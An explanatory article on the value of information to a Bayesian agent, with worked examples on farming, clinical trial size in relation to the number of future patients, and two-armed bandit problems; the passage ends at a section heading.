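# The value of information to a Bayesian agent with rival world-models, and how it depends on the planning horizon

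## What an experiment is worth and why the horizon matters

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it sees a piece of evidence before acting than if it acts without it. The idea comes from Bayesian decision theory, which studies how agents choose when they assign probabilities to what they do not know. Economists, statisticians, health researchers and engineers use it to decide whether a survey, trial or laboratory test is worth its price. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) traces the idea to George Stigler's work on buyers searching for the best price, Ronald Howard's work in decision theory, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work on choosing the best of several alternatives after measuring some of them.

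An experiment here means an action that the agent takes at least partly because the result will change its probabilities. Most experiments involve an immediate loss but improve many later decisions. Their value therefore depends on how many later decisions the agent counts, so two agents with the same beliefs, facing the same immediate loss, can rightly disagree about whether to run an experiment if their planning horizons differ.

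### World-models and Bayes' rule

A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and each payoff after each possible action. Suppose a farmer sows one of two varieties of wheat every year, a familiar one (option a) or a new one (option b). Under model B, the new variety suits the soil and pays 1 unit more per year than the familiar one. Under model A, it does not suit the soil and pays 1 unit less. The farmer's prior probability for model B is 0.1. For simplicity, we assume that harvests vary so much with the weather that the farmer learns nothing from them and can tell the models apart only with a separate test.

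Bayes' rule fixes how a result should change the prior:

P(B | result) = P(result | B) × P(B) / P(result)

Suppose a cheap soil kit is right 80% of the time, whichever model is true. A positive result points to B, and has probability 0.8 if B is true and 0.2 if A is. The overall probability of a positive is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the posterior for B after a positive is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. After a negative it is about 0.03. The kit is a discriminating experiment because each result is likely under one model and unlikely under the other, but a single positive still leaves B less probable than A.

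### Two formulas

Write u(x, m) for the payoff per period of action x if world-model m is true, and p(m) for the agent's probability of m. The best the agent can expect per period is

V(p) = maxₓ Σₘ p(m) u(x, m)

If the agent will see a result r first, it will choose with the posterior pᵣ in place of p. The value of information is the average of what it can then expect, minus what it can expect now:

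VoI = Σᵣ P(r) V(pᵣ) − V(p)

The value of perfect information is the same difference for a test that reveals the true model with certainty:

VPI = Σₘ p(m) maxₓ u(x, m) − V(p)

No experiment can be worth more than this, and so it serves as a ceiling on what the agent should pay.

The farmer's payoffs are all relative to option a, sowing the old variety. Without a test, option b has an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per year, so the farmer chooses a and V is 0. With perfect knowledge, the farmer would switch to b in the one case in ten where B is true and gain 1 per year, so the value of perfect information is 0.1 per year.

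### Why free information cannot hurt a Bayesian

The value of information is never negative, and the proof takes only a few lines. By Bayes' rule, P(r) pᵣ(m) = p(m) P(r | m). Put this into the first term of VoI:

Σᵣ P(r) V(pᵣ) = Σᵣ maxₓ Σₘ p(m) P(r | m) u(x, m)

≥ maxₓ Σᵣ Σₘ p(m) P(r | m) u(x, m) = V(p)

On the first line the agent picks the best action separately for each result. On the second it must pick one action for all results. It could make that same choice on the first line, so the first line cannot be smaller. (The last equality holds because the probabilities of the results under any one model sum to 1.) Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total net income. If it can give each state the tax regime that works best there, it will do at least as well as with the best single regime for the whole country.

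The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967, and the result is usually called Good's theorem, but there were earlier versions. Frank Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, written in the 1920s but not published until 1990, contains one, and L. J. Savage proved another in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 argument by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who had visited Cambridge the year before and read another of Ramsey's papers there in manuscript.

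De Lara and Gossner (2019) show in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has zero value if and only if some action that is best now remains best after every possible result. Otherwise its value is strictly positive. An experiment can therefore change the agent's beliefs a great deal and still have no value, if the same action remains best whatever the result.

The theorem rests on several assumptions, each of which has a counterexample. Looking must be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that it takes no time or money and forgoes no other opportunities. It also must not change the world or the payoffs. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the match is needed, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it used it up. In a milder case, from *Counterexamples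 to Good's Theorem*, a reader learns who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The information is free and accurate, but it spoils the novel, which would otherwise have been the better choice.

Skyrms points out that the proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to be brainwashed, or who knows that they compulsively pick the worst bet, has reason to avoid evidence.

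The agent must also be able to tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one step either way, so if it is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer now gives "even" a probability of two thirds, although the true number is odd. Likewise, whenever the true number is even, the viewer gives "odd" a probability of two thirds. If two bets are on sale at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar on odd and the other a dollar on even, a viewer who looks will always buy the losing bet, while one who doesn't look will buy neither. The example depends on the disputed view that, when perception is inexact, people can receive evidence without knowing that it is the evidence they received.

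Finally, the theorem assumes Savage's decision theory and precise probabilities. Skyrms shows that it fails for evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how good the news of the act would be. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. If the predictor is equally reliable about people who peek, an evidential agent refuses a free peek because it knows that it would then take both boxes, which would be bad news about the million. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem also does not hold for agents whose probabilities are ranges rather than single numbers, at least under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents.

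None of this troubles the farmer, except for the first condition. Soil tests cost money.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose a laboratory charges a single payment of 5 to settle the question with certainty before the first sowing. The horizon H is the number of future periods whose payoffs the agent counts. A tenant with a twenty-year lease has a horizon of 20, and an owner who plans for sixty years has a horizon of 60.

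The laboratory's answer is useful in every one of those years. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems*, contrast information with a prize in just this respect: a prize brings its benefit when it arrives, whereas information goes on helping from then on. Over H years the test is worth 0.1H − 5, which is positive only beyond 50 years. In general,

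break-even horizon = cost of the experiment / value of information per period

The tenant would lose 3 units on average by paying for the test, and the owner would gain 1. Both think there is a 0.9 probability that the test will confirm the old variety is the right one. The owner still pays for it because, if the old variety turns out to be wrong, the correction is worth 60 units.

Many agents have no fixed last period. Instead they multiply each further period's payoff by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a unit next year counts as 0.9, a unit the year after as 0.81, and so on. One way to read the number is as a lease with a one-in-ten chance of ending each year. The whole future then counts as

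γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

undiscounted periods. For γ = 0.9 this is 9, and the laboratory test is worth 0.9 − 5, a clear loss. For γ = 0.99 it is 99, and the test is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. The switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.98. (Counting the present period as well gives the more common rule of thumb that the effective horizon is 1 / (1 − γ), here 10 and 100.) Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 look like close neighbours, but they differ by a factor of eleven in how much future they let in.

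A small prior on model B lowers the value of the test, so a longer horizon is needed to justify it. If the farmer gives model B a probability of one in a billion, perfect information is worth a billionth of a unit per year and the threshold rises to five billion years. No farmer plans that far ahead, but the threshold is still finite. As long as the prior is above zero and the cost comes only once, some horizon is long enough to justify the test.

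A longer horizon does not make every experiment more valuable. If no result could change the agent's action, the experiment's value per period is zero, so its total value is zero at any horizon. If a test causes a permanent loss, that loss also grows with the horizon. When the agent can choose how much to test, the best amount usually increases with the horizon.

### Look-ahead depth

An agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it counts payoffs, is distinct from its look-ahead depth, which is how many rounds of learning it takes into account when it chooses. For example, an agent can have a horizon of a thousand years and a look-ahead depth of one.

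Suppose each use of the earlier soil kit, which is right 80% of the time, costs 1. The farmer should sow the new variety only if B is more probable than A. A positive result raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.31, and a negative result lowers it to 0.03. Because the old variety remains the better choice after either result, a single use of the kit is worth nothing at any horizon.

Two positives, however, raise B to 0.64, which gives option b an expected advantage of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 per year. Two positives in a row have a probability of 0.1, so the pair of tests is worth 0.028 per year. The farmer needs the second test only if the first is positive, which happens 26% of the time. The expected cost is therefore 1.26, and the break-even horizon is 1.26 / 0.028 = 45 years.

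To find this plan, the agent has to treat its own probabilities as part of the situation it plans from. These probabilities are its belief state. "B at 0.31 with one test left" is a different position from "B at 0.1 with one test left", in the way that two chess positions differ, and it has a different value. Write W(n, p) for the value of holding probabilities p with n tests still available. Then

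W(n, p) = the larger of H × V(p) and −1 + Σᵣ P(r) W(n − 1, pᵣ)

The first entry is the value of stopping and choosing a variety, and the second is the value of testing once more. With a horizon of 60 years, a belief of 0.64 is worth 60 × 0.28 = 16.8. At a belief of 0.31, another positive has a probability of about 0.38, so testing again is worth 0.38 × 16.8 − 1, or roughly 5.5. At the starting point, a first test is worth 0.26 × 5.5 − 1, or about 0.4, so the plan is only just worthwhile.

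A planner that looks one test ahead never gets there. It compares stopping, worth 0, with paying 1 for a result that changes nothing, and it stops. Since it never runs the first test, it never reaches the belief state at which the second would look attractive. Lengthening its horizon does not help, while deepening its look-ahead does:

| Tests the planner takes into account | Gain per year | Expected cost | Break-even horizon |
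|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | none |
| Two, the second only after a positive | 0.028 | 1.26 | 45 years |
| Three, stopping at the first negative | 0.044 | 1.36 | 31 years |

With no limit on the number of tests, the break-even horizon settles at about 27 years. The apparent break-even horizon therefore depends on both the world and how well the agent plans.

Laboratory scientists face the same difficulty with noisy measurements. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) likens a single noisy experiment to judging a baseball hitter by one turn at bat. With this much noise, the value of repeating an experiment follows an S-curve, flat at first and then steep, so scoring each experiment by the gain from running it once gives very little guidance. If the second repetition adds more value than the first, the scientist is on the flat part of the curve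 and should instead calculate the gain from a block of repetitions.

### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave this pattern a general form in 1984. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) summarises their result as showing that the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero in a seemingly general model. Since free information never hurts, any information that has value must show increasing returns over some range. This is unusual for an economic good, whose first unit is normally worth the most.

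The farmer's problem shows how the value of a test depends on its accuracy. Suppose the kit has accuracy q and can be used only once. If q is between 0.5 (a coin toss) and 0.9, no result can raise the probability of B above one half, so the kit is worthless. Above 0.9, the kit is worth q − 0.9 per year, which rises linearly to 0.1 for a perfect test.

A small piece of evidence is worth most to an agent who is undecided between two actions. De Lara and Gossner consider a householder who may insure a good against loss and who can learn whether the probability of loss is slightly higher or slightly lower than they thought, by an amount ε. If the householder's initial estimate is well below the point where insurance becomes worthwhile, the information is worth nothing for small ε. If they already hold a policy and would only adjust the cover, its value is proportional to ε², which is positive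 but tiny. If they are exactly undecided about whether to insure, its value is proportional to ε.

Radner and Stiglitz's result should not be read too broadly, because it depends on how one measures the quantity of information, an objection they partly raised themselves. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the posterior is expected to move from the prior, and for each quantity picks the experiment most useful to the agent. Returns then never increase, and the first small amount of information has positive value. If one instead picks the least useful experiment of each size, the first small amount is almost always worthless. In the farmer's case, a laboratory that has a 1% chance of finding the true answer, and otherwise reports nothing, is worth 0.001 per year. It provides very little information on average, but does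 so through a rare decisive result rather than a constant weak hint, so a planner with a look-ahead depth of one will value it correctly. Look-ahead depth matters most where evidence comes in pieces that are each too weak to change the action.

### Ranking experiments

So far the worth of an experiment has depended on the payoffs. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is better than another for every agent, whatever its payoffs. *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2023) restates his answer. Experiment f is at least as valuable as experiment g in all decision problems exactly when one could produce g from f by adding noise, without any further knowledge of the truth. For example, randomly flipping the perfect laboratory test's answer one time in five gives the 80% soil kit, so nobody should prefer the kit at the same price.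 Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. One instrument might have an error that is uniform within a third of a unit either way, and another an error that is uniform within half a unit. Neither is a noisy version of the other, although the first looks better.

Blackwell's ranking covers a single decision. When decisions are repeated, it also matters when the information arrives. Renou and Venel, and independently Whitmeyer and Williams, found equivalent ways to rank streams of information for agents that face the same decision in every period and discount the future. Each stream can be reduced to one averaged experiment, which picks a period at random, with probabilities proportional to the discount weights, and shows the agent everything the stream has revealed by that period. One stream is better than another for all repeated decisions with those weights exactly when its averaged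 experiment ranks higher in Blackwell's sense.

Renou and Venel illustrate this with two periods of equal weight. Source f reveals nothing in the first period and the truth in the second. Source g gives a signal in the first period that is right 7 times in 12, and nothing in the second. Averaged over the periods, f is equivalent to a source that reveals the truth half the time and nothing otherwise. Guessing when it reveals nothing produces a signal that is right three times in four, and adding noise can lower that to 7 in 12. So f is better for every agent that weights the periods equally, despite the delay. An agent that puts 90% of the weight on the first period could produce only a 55% signal from f, which is less accurate than g's, so for that agent the two sources have no general ranking.

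With three periods, an agent's preference between two sources of information can switch more than once as the agent becomes more patient. In another of Renou and Venel's examples, the first source has a tiny chance of revealing the truth at once and otherwise reveals it in period three. The second reveals it in period two with some probability, for example 0.4, and otherwise never. An agent that cares only about the first period prefers the first source, because only that source can reveal the truth immediately. An agent with a discount factor of one half prefers the second, and one that weighs all three periods equally prefers the first again. By contrast, the decision whether to run a single test at a fixed price changes only once as the horizon lengthens.

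Whitmeyer and Williams assume that information arrives regardless of what the agent does. Renou and Venel start with the same assumption and then drop it, because in many problems the decision and the experiment are the same act. For example, a seller learns about demand only at the prices it charges. The comparison then becomes much harder, because each choice both earns a payoff and determines what the agent will know when it makes the next one.

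## A medical trial for a known number of future patients

A doctor choosing between two treatments faces the farmer's problem, with patients in place of years. Each patient in a trial adds to what doctors know, which can benefit every patient they treat afterwards. In 1963 the statisticians Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton independently used this to work out how large a trial should be. Their answers depend on how many people will need the treatment, which the usual methods for planning trials leave out.

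### The patient horizon

Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, supposes that N patients will have a disease and that doctors will give each of them one of two treatments. A trial takes 2n of these patients, n on each treatment. The remaining N − 2n then get whichever treatment did better. The only cost Colton counts is that of giving a patient the worse treatment. If δ is the true difference between the treatments, the expected loss is

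loss = δ × [n + (N − 2n) × P(the trial picks the worse treatment)]

The n inside the brackets is the number of patients in the trial who get the worse treatment, which is half the trial whatever the result. A larger trial raises n but lowers the probability of choosing the worse treatment for everyone else.

*N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* compares the two extremes of trial size. If all N patients enter the trial, half of them get the worse treatment and nobody is left to benefit from the answer. If there is no trial and doctors guess, each patient again has a 50/50 chance of getting the better treatment. The best trial size is between these extremes.

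Like the farmer's horizon H, N is the number of payoffs that the answer can improve. Statisticians call it the patient horizon. Colton takes it to be finite because doctors will use the winning treatment only until another drug or form of therapy is ready for testing. N is therefore roughly the number of new cases per year times the number of years until then. It varies widely between diseases. According to *Randomization Restrictions* (2025), it is at most 200,000 for a rare disease in the United States and about 6,600 for a disease that counts as ultra-rare under the criteria used in England and Scotland.

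Colton also shows that the best trial never takes more than a third of the patients. If outcomes are so noisy that little can be learned even from a large trial, the expected benefit to each later patient grows like √n. The total benefit is then proportional to (N − 2n)√n, which is largest at n = N/6, when the 2n patients in the trial are a third of the total. When more can be learned from each patient, the best trial takes a smaller share of the N patients. How fast that share shrinks as N grows depends on which world-models the doctors think possible.

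### Two rival hypotheses and the logarithmic law

Suppose doctors know that one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 40%, but don't know which is which. There are only two world-models, and evidence that distinguishes them builds up quickly.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test for such cases in the 1940s. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, each equally likely beforehand. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Wald's test stops when the odds reach a chosen level in either direction.

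To reach odds of 100 to 1, the lead must be log 100 / log 1.5 = 11.4. The true coin's lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per toss on average, so this takes about 11.4 / 0.2 = 57 tosses. Odds of 10,000 to 1 require a lead of 22.7 and about 114 tosses, so doubling the tosses multiplies the odds by 100. Actual tests run slightly longer because the lead must be a whole number.

In the medical version each patient counts as one toss, whichever treatment they get. A cure on treatment A and a failure on treatment B both multiply the odds that A is better by 1.5. The chance of a wrong verdict therefore falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−kn), where n is the average number of patients per treatment and k is 2 × 0.2 × log 1.5 = 0.162. The expected number of patients who get the worse treatment is then about

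n + N e^(−kn)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = kN e^(−kn), and so

n = log(kN) / k

For 10,000 patients this is about 46 per treatment, or 91 in all. For a million patients it is 148 in all. Every hundredfold increase in N adds 57 patients to the trial, which is the number needed to make its conclusion a hundred times less likely to be wrong. At the best n, the expected number of later patients who get the worse treatment is 1/k, or about six, regardless of N.

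If doctors must fix the size of the trial in advance, the chance of a wrong verdict still falls exponentially with the number of patients in the trial, but more slowly. Cutting that chance tenfold takes about 113 more patients in a large trial, compared with 28 under Wald's rule. The best trial is therefore larger, though its size still grows like log N.

### Near-ties and the square-root law

Doctors rarely know that the treatments differ by exactly 20 percentage points. If the difference can take any value, it may be very small, and then doctors can easily pick the wrong treatment even after a large trial.

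With n patients per treatment, chance alone produces differences between the two groups of around 1/√n. A much larger true difference will show up, while a smaller one may be hidden. The prior probability of a difference that small is itself proportional to 1/√n, and choosing wrongly in that case costs each later patient only about 1/√n. Multiplying these gives an expected loss per later patient proportional to 1/n. The total loss therefore has the form

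an + bN/n

where a and b don't depend on N. It is smallest when n = √(bN/a), so the best trial grows like the square root of N.

Cheng, Su and Berry proved this law in 2003 for treatments that either succeed or fail. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, extended it to many other kinds of outcome and to gains that are not simply proportional to the success rate. In the simplest case, where the gain from a treatment is its success rate, their formula for the number of patients on treatment 1 is

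n₁ = √( N × ∫ v(s) f(s, s) ds / (2 × (E[max(s₁, s₂)] − E[s₁])) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the unknown success rates. For a treatment with success rate s, v(s) = s(1 − s) is the variance of a single patient's outcome, and f(s, s) is the prior density of a tie at s. The numerator is large when outcomes are noisy and ties are likely, which makes continuing a trial more useful. The denominator is twice the expected loss from giving a patient treatment 1 instead of the better treatment.

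Suppose the doctors know nothing about either treatment and consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The integral of s(1 − s) is 1/6. The better of two such treatments has an expected success rate of 2/3, and either one alone has 1/2, so the difference is also 1/6. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, identifies this last figure as the value of perfect information per patient. The sixths cancel, leaving

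n = √(N/2)

for each treatment. For 10,000 patients this is about 71, and for a million it is 707.

| Patients in all | In the trial, if the cure rates are known to be 60% and 40% | In the trial, if any success rates are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91 | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 148 | 1,414 |
| 100,000,000 | 205 | 14,142 |

The middle column assumes Wald's stopping rule and the right-hand column assumes a fixed trial size, so the rates of growth matter more than the individual entries. When any success rates are possible, most of the extra patients in a larger trial go toward distinguishing treatments that are almost equally good. This is worthwhile only because so many later patients will each gain a little.

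With uniform priors, the expected loss compared with perfect knowledge is n/3 + N/(6n) cures. For N = 10,000 and n = 71, this is 47 cures. Guessing would lose 1,667, so a trial of 141 people captures about 97% of the value of perfect information. The exact size of the trial matters little. Overestimating N by a factor of four doubles the size of the trial but raises the expected loss by only a quarter.

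One of Stallard and colleagues' examples also shows that missing the optimal trial size can make little difference to the expected outcome. The trial is of a vaccine for Navajo children against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. About 5,400 Navajo children are born each year, so the patient horizon over 20 years is 108,000. The best trial gives the vaccine to 3,162 children and a placebo to 1,585, with more on the vaccine because the prior favours it. The square-root formula gives 3,524 and 2,089. The formula's trial includes almost 900 more children, but the expected number of cases over the 20 years is 417.4, compared with 416.9 for the exact optimum.

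The law also holds when the number of patients is not fixed. Stallard and colleagues show that, with a discount factor γ per patient, the same formula applies with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), in place of N. The horizon ends when a new treatment makes the comparison obsolete, just as the farmer's ends with the lease. With γ = 0.9999, the expected number of patients is 10,000, and the trial should again have 71 people on each treatment.

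### A haemophilia trial

*Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* (Pearce, Hee and colleagues, 2018) applies the calculation to severe haemophilia A, a rare disease in which the blood lacks a clotting factor and bleeding damages the joints. It compares the standard treatment, which supplies the clotting factor on demand, with tailored prophylaxis, which supplies it preventively on a schedule fitted to the patient. Earlier data on a few dozen patients suggest that 79% avoid visible joint damage with prophylaxis and 55% with on-demand treatment. The prior for the difference therefore has a mean of 24 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 12.

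If each avoided case of joint damage is valued at $400,000, prophylaxis has an expected benefit of $96,000 per patient and costs an extra $61,032 per patient. The trial costs $1 million plus $5,000 for each participant. With 200 new cases a year for 20 years, N is 4,000. Only one patient in five joins while the trial is recruiting, so a trial of n people (here n counts both groups) leaves 4,000 − 5n patients to benefit from its result.

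The best design has 46 participants, 23 on each treatment, and an expected gain of $141 million over keeping everyone on the standard treatment. Its standard of proof is very lenient, since the trial would favour prophylaxis 36% of the time if the two treatments were equally effective.

This leniency follows from the prior. Prophylaxis pays for itself if it prevents joint damage in at least 15 more patients out of every 100 than the standard treatment does. Doctors start with an estimate of 24, and a result of 5 in a trial this small would lower that estimate to about 15. They should therefore adopt prophylaxis if it wins by at least 5 percentage points in the trial.

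On the same figures, adopting prophylaxis immediately with no trial would be worth about $140 million, so the best trial improves on the doctors' existing judgement by only about $1.4 million. Perfect information would be worth $28 million, but collecting it takes time, and for every participant four other patients stay on a treatment that is probably worse. The break-even horizon in this case is about 3,000 patients, below which the trial is not worth running.

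That threshold depends heavily on how undecided the doctors are. If prophylaxis had no extra cost, they would already be confident in it, and a trial would be worthwhile only if N were above 390,000. If the extra cost exactly equalled the expected benefit, a trial would be worthwhile once N reached about 200.

Pearce and colleagues compare their design with a conventional trial of 268 people, which has an expected gain of only $109 million. They calculated the 268 by mistakenly setting the chance of missing an effect worth $24,819 per patient at 0.8, when the convention is to set the chance of detecting it at 0.8. A trial that met the convention would need about 1,680 people, more than twice as many as could ever enrol. The comparison is still reasonable, because a conventional trial designed to detect an effect that just covers the extra cost of prophylaxis would need about 278 people.

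### Trials sized by fixed error rates

Most trials follow a different rule. Planners assume that the new treatment has no advantage, and choose how often they are willing to reject this assumption when it is true (the type I error rate). They then choose an effect they would not want to miss and the probability of detecting it (the power). The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) gives the conventional values as 0.025 for the type I error rate and 80% or 90% for the power.

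To distinguish success rates of 50% and 60% with 90% power, the standard calculation gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 515

patients per treatment. N does not appear. If only 1,000 people will ever have the disease, the trial needs more patients than exist, while the square-root law with uniform priors would put 22 on each treatment. The conventional trial would be the right size for about 530,000 patients. For a common disease it is too small. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, and over ten years that many patients would justify about 1,400 on each treatment.

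After the trial, doctors following the conventional rule keep the old treatment unless the new one passes the test, while those following Colton's rule use whichever treatment now has the higher expected value. In one of Stallard and colleagues' examples, the best design would lead doctors to adopt a drug 39% of the time if its success rate were exactly at the point where adopting it makes no difference. That is sixteen times the conventional error rate, but by their accounting a mistake at that point does no harm. The same design would lead doctors to adopt a clearly useful drug 99.9% of the time.

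*Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* reports that late-stage trials for the rarest diseases are significantly smaller than those for less rare ones. Pearce and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers are already giving up the conventional error rates when they cannot find enough patients. The value of information would give researchers a principled way to decide how far to depart from those rates.

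Another approach, from the economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov, needs no prior. They look for a trial large enough that the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment stays below some small amount ε, whatever the true effects are. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) sets out the method, and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) suggests that clinical researchers should choose ε, much as they already choose the smallest effect that matters to patients. These trials are much smaller than conventional ones, but their size does not depend on N, so the method can't show when a larger population justifies a larger trial.

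### Whether some patients may bear the cost for others

Colton's formula adds up losses across patients, so a large enough N can justify almost any loss to the people in the trial. With a million patients and uniform priors, the best trial has 1,414 participants and cures about 236 fewer of them than if all had received the better treatment. Many doctors would object that they owe each patient the best care available and may not trade it against benefits to strangers. For small trials, *9th European Conference on Rare Diseases & Orphan Products (ECRD Vienna 2018)* (2018) recommends decision rules in a formal Bayesian framework, but it also says that the well-being of the individual trial patient must have priority.

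One reply is that the participants lose nothing by taking part. With uniform priors, each treatment has an expected success rate of one half, so a patient has the same expected chance of a cure inside the trial or outside it. The 236 cures are a loss only in comparison with giving every participant the better treatment, and nobody yet knows which one that is. Without the trial, those cures would still be lost, and doctors would still have to guess which treatment to give later patients.

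This works well when the doctors are undecided, but in the haemophilia example they expect prophylaxis to be worth about $35,000 more per patient after its extra cost. The trial would still give half the participants the treatment the doctors expect to be worse. A strict rule that each participant's well-being comes first would forbid that trial, but by the calculation it is worth running for any N above 3,000. The conflict is greatest in cases like this, where the evidence favours one treatment but is not conclusive.

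Consent is a partial answer, since people can volunteer to help others. But consent requires them to understand what they are volunteering for, and some participants believe the trial's goal is to improve their own outcomes. Berry cites Meurer and colleagues on this "therapeutic misconception".

Berry accepts that participants matter as much as later patients and concludes that a trial should aim to treat both groups well, which usually means changing the choice of treatment as results come in. The Belmont Report, the 1970s statement of research ethics that US researchers still follow, separates research from treating patients, and Berry considers it outdated. In Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal inherited condition that affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States, Berry would not randomise but would give every available patient the new therapy until the death rate showed that it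 was no improvement.

### Why the method is rare

Stallard and colleagues say that researchers have "very rarely" used the approach, although statisticians have been proposing versions of it for more than 50 years. Colton foresaw one difficulty, that a doctor can find it harder to put every consequence on a single scale than to choose error rates. Colton's model therefore counts only the harm of the worse treatment. Pearce and colleagues do use a single scale, and their result depends on the $400,000 they assign to an undamaged set of joints.

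Another obstacle is that a more confident prior generally leads to a smaller trial and sometimes to none, so a company that believes in its drug could argue for skipping the test. Regulators have good reason to be wary of that argument. A small trial may also fail to persuade doctors who don't share its designers' prior, in which case fewer than N patients will benefit from the result. Stallard and colleagues' formula leaves this out, because it assumes that the gain from a treatment depends only on how well it works.

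Uncertainty about N seems a weaker objection, since a fourfold error does little harm. But the horizon can run out while the trial is still going on. When Berry was designing a breast cancer trial for women aged 65 and over, the US National Cancer Institute wanted at least 1,800 participants. Berry estimated that recruiting and following them would take at least 15 years, by which time the question would probably no longer be of interest. The institute eventually agreed to a design that could stop early, and the trial stopped recruiting at 633 participants.

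Recent work has made the approach easier to propose. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (2025) weighs the cost of recruiting each extra patient against the reduced risk of adopting the wrong treatment. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* (2025) uses decision theory to choose error rates for a small preliminary trial and the main trial that may follow it.

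The FDA's draft guidance goes further than either in that it comes from the body that approves the drugs. The guidance, which is not binding, would let a company and the agency agree to drop the fixed type I error rate and define success as whatever minimises expected loss, counting the harm of both approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one. Its examples of what else might count are the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments, but not the number of future patients. Industry representatives responded by asking the agency to spell out when decision-theoretic criteria are appropriate and to treat small populations as a separate case, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance*.

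## Giving up a known payoff to try an unknown one

In Colton's design, doctors run a trial and then apply what they learned. They could instead use all earlier results to choose each patient's treatment, so that each choice both treats someone and adds to the evidence. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, showed how to calculate, from two small samples, the probability that one treatment is better than the other, and offered the method as an aid to planning further research. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019) credits Thompson with the first statement of the problem in its title. The name comes from a gambler who faces two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing how often each pays.

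In the simplest version, one option yields a reward of 1 with a known probability s and otherwise yields nothing. The other yields 1 with an unknown probability x, and the agent considers every value of x from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each pull of the unknown option gives the agent information about x as well as a chance at the reward. The agent learns nothing from the known option because it already knows s. The problem is to find the highest s that an agent with n pulls should pass up to try the unknown option.

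### One, two and three pulls

With this uniform prior, an option that has succeeded a times and failed b times succeeds on the next pull with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). This probability is 1/2 before any pull, 2/3 after one success, 1/3 after one failure and 3/4 after two successes. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) combines this rule with backward induction, which solves the last pull first and works back towards the present.

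With only one pull, the agent cannot use what it learns. It compares s with 1/2, so the break-even value of s is 1/2.

With two pulls, suppose s is between 1/2 and 2/3 and the agent tries the unknown option first. It expects 1/2 from that pull. After a success it should pull the same option again, for an expected 2/3. After a failure it should switch to the known option, for s. Each result has a probability of 1/2, so the plan is worth

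1/2 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × s = 5/6 + s/2

Taking the known option twice is worth 2s. The two plans are equal when 3s/2 = 5/6, so s = 5/9, or about 0.556. At that point the agent gives up 1/18 on the first pull and expects to recover it on the second.

With three pulls, the agent needs the value of the last two pulls after each possible first result. After a failure, the unknown option has an expected success rate of only 1/3, and for s near 0.6 the agent does best to take the known option twice, for 2s. After a success, it should try the unknown option again. It expects 2/3 from the second pull. If that succeeds too, the third pull is worth 3/4, and if it fails, the agent switches to s. The last two pulls are then worth

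2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × s = 7/6 + s/3

The whole plan is therefore worth

1/2 + ½ × (7/6 + s/3) + ½ × 2s = 13/12 + 7s/6

The known option is worth 3s over three pulls. Setting this equal to 13/12 + 7s/6, the value of trying the unknown option first, gives 11s/6 = 13/12, so s = 13/22, or about 0.591. The same method gives s = 77/125, or 0.616, for four pulls.

### Why the break-even value tends to 1

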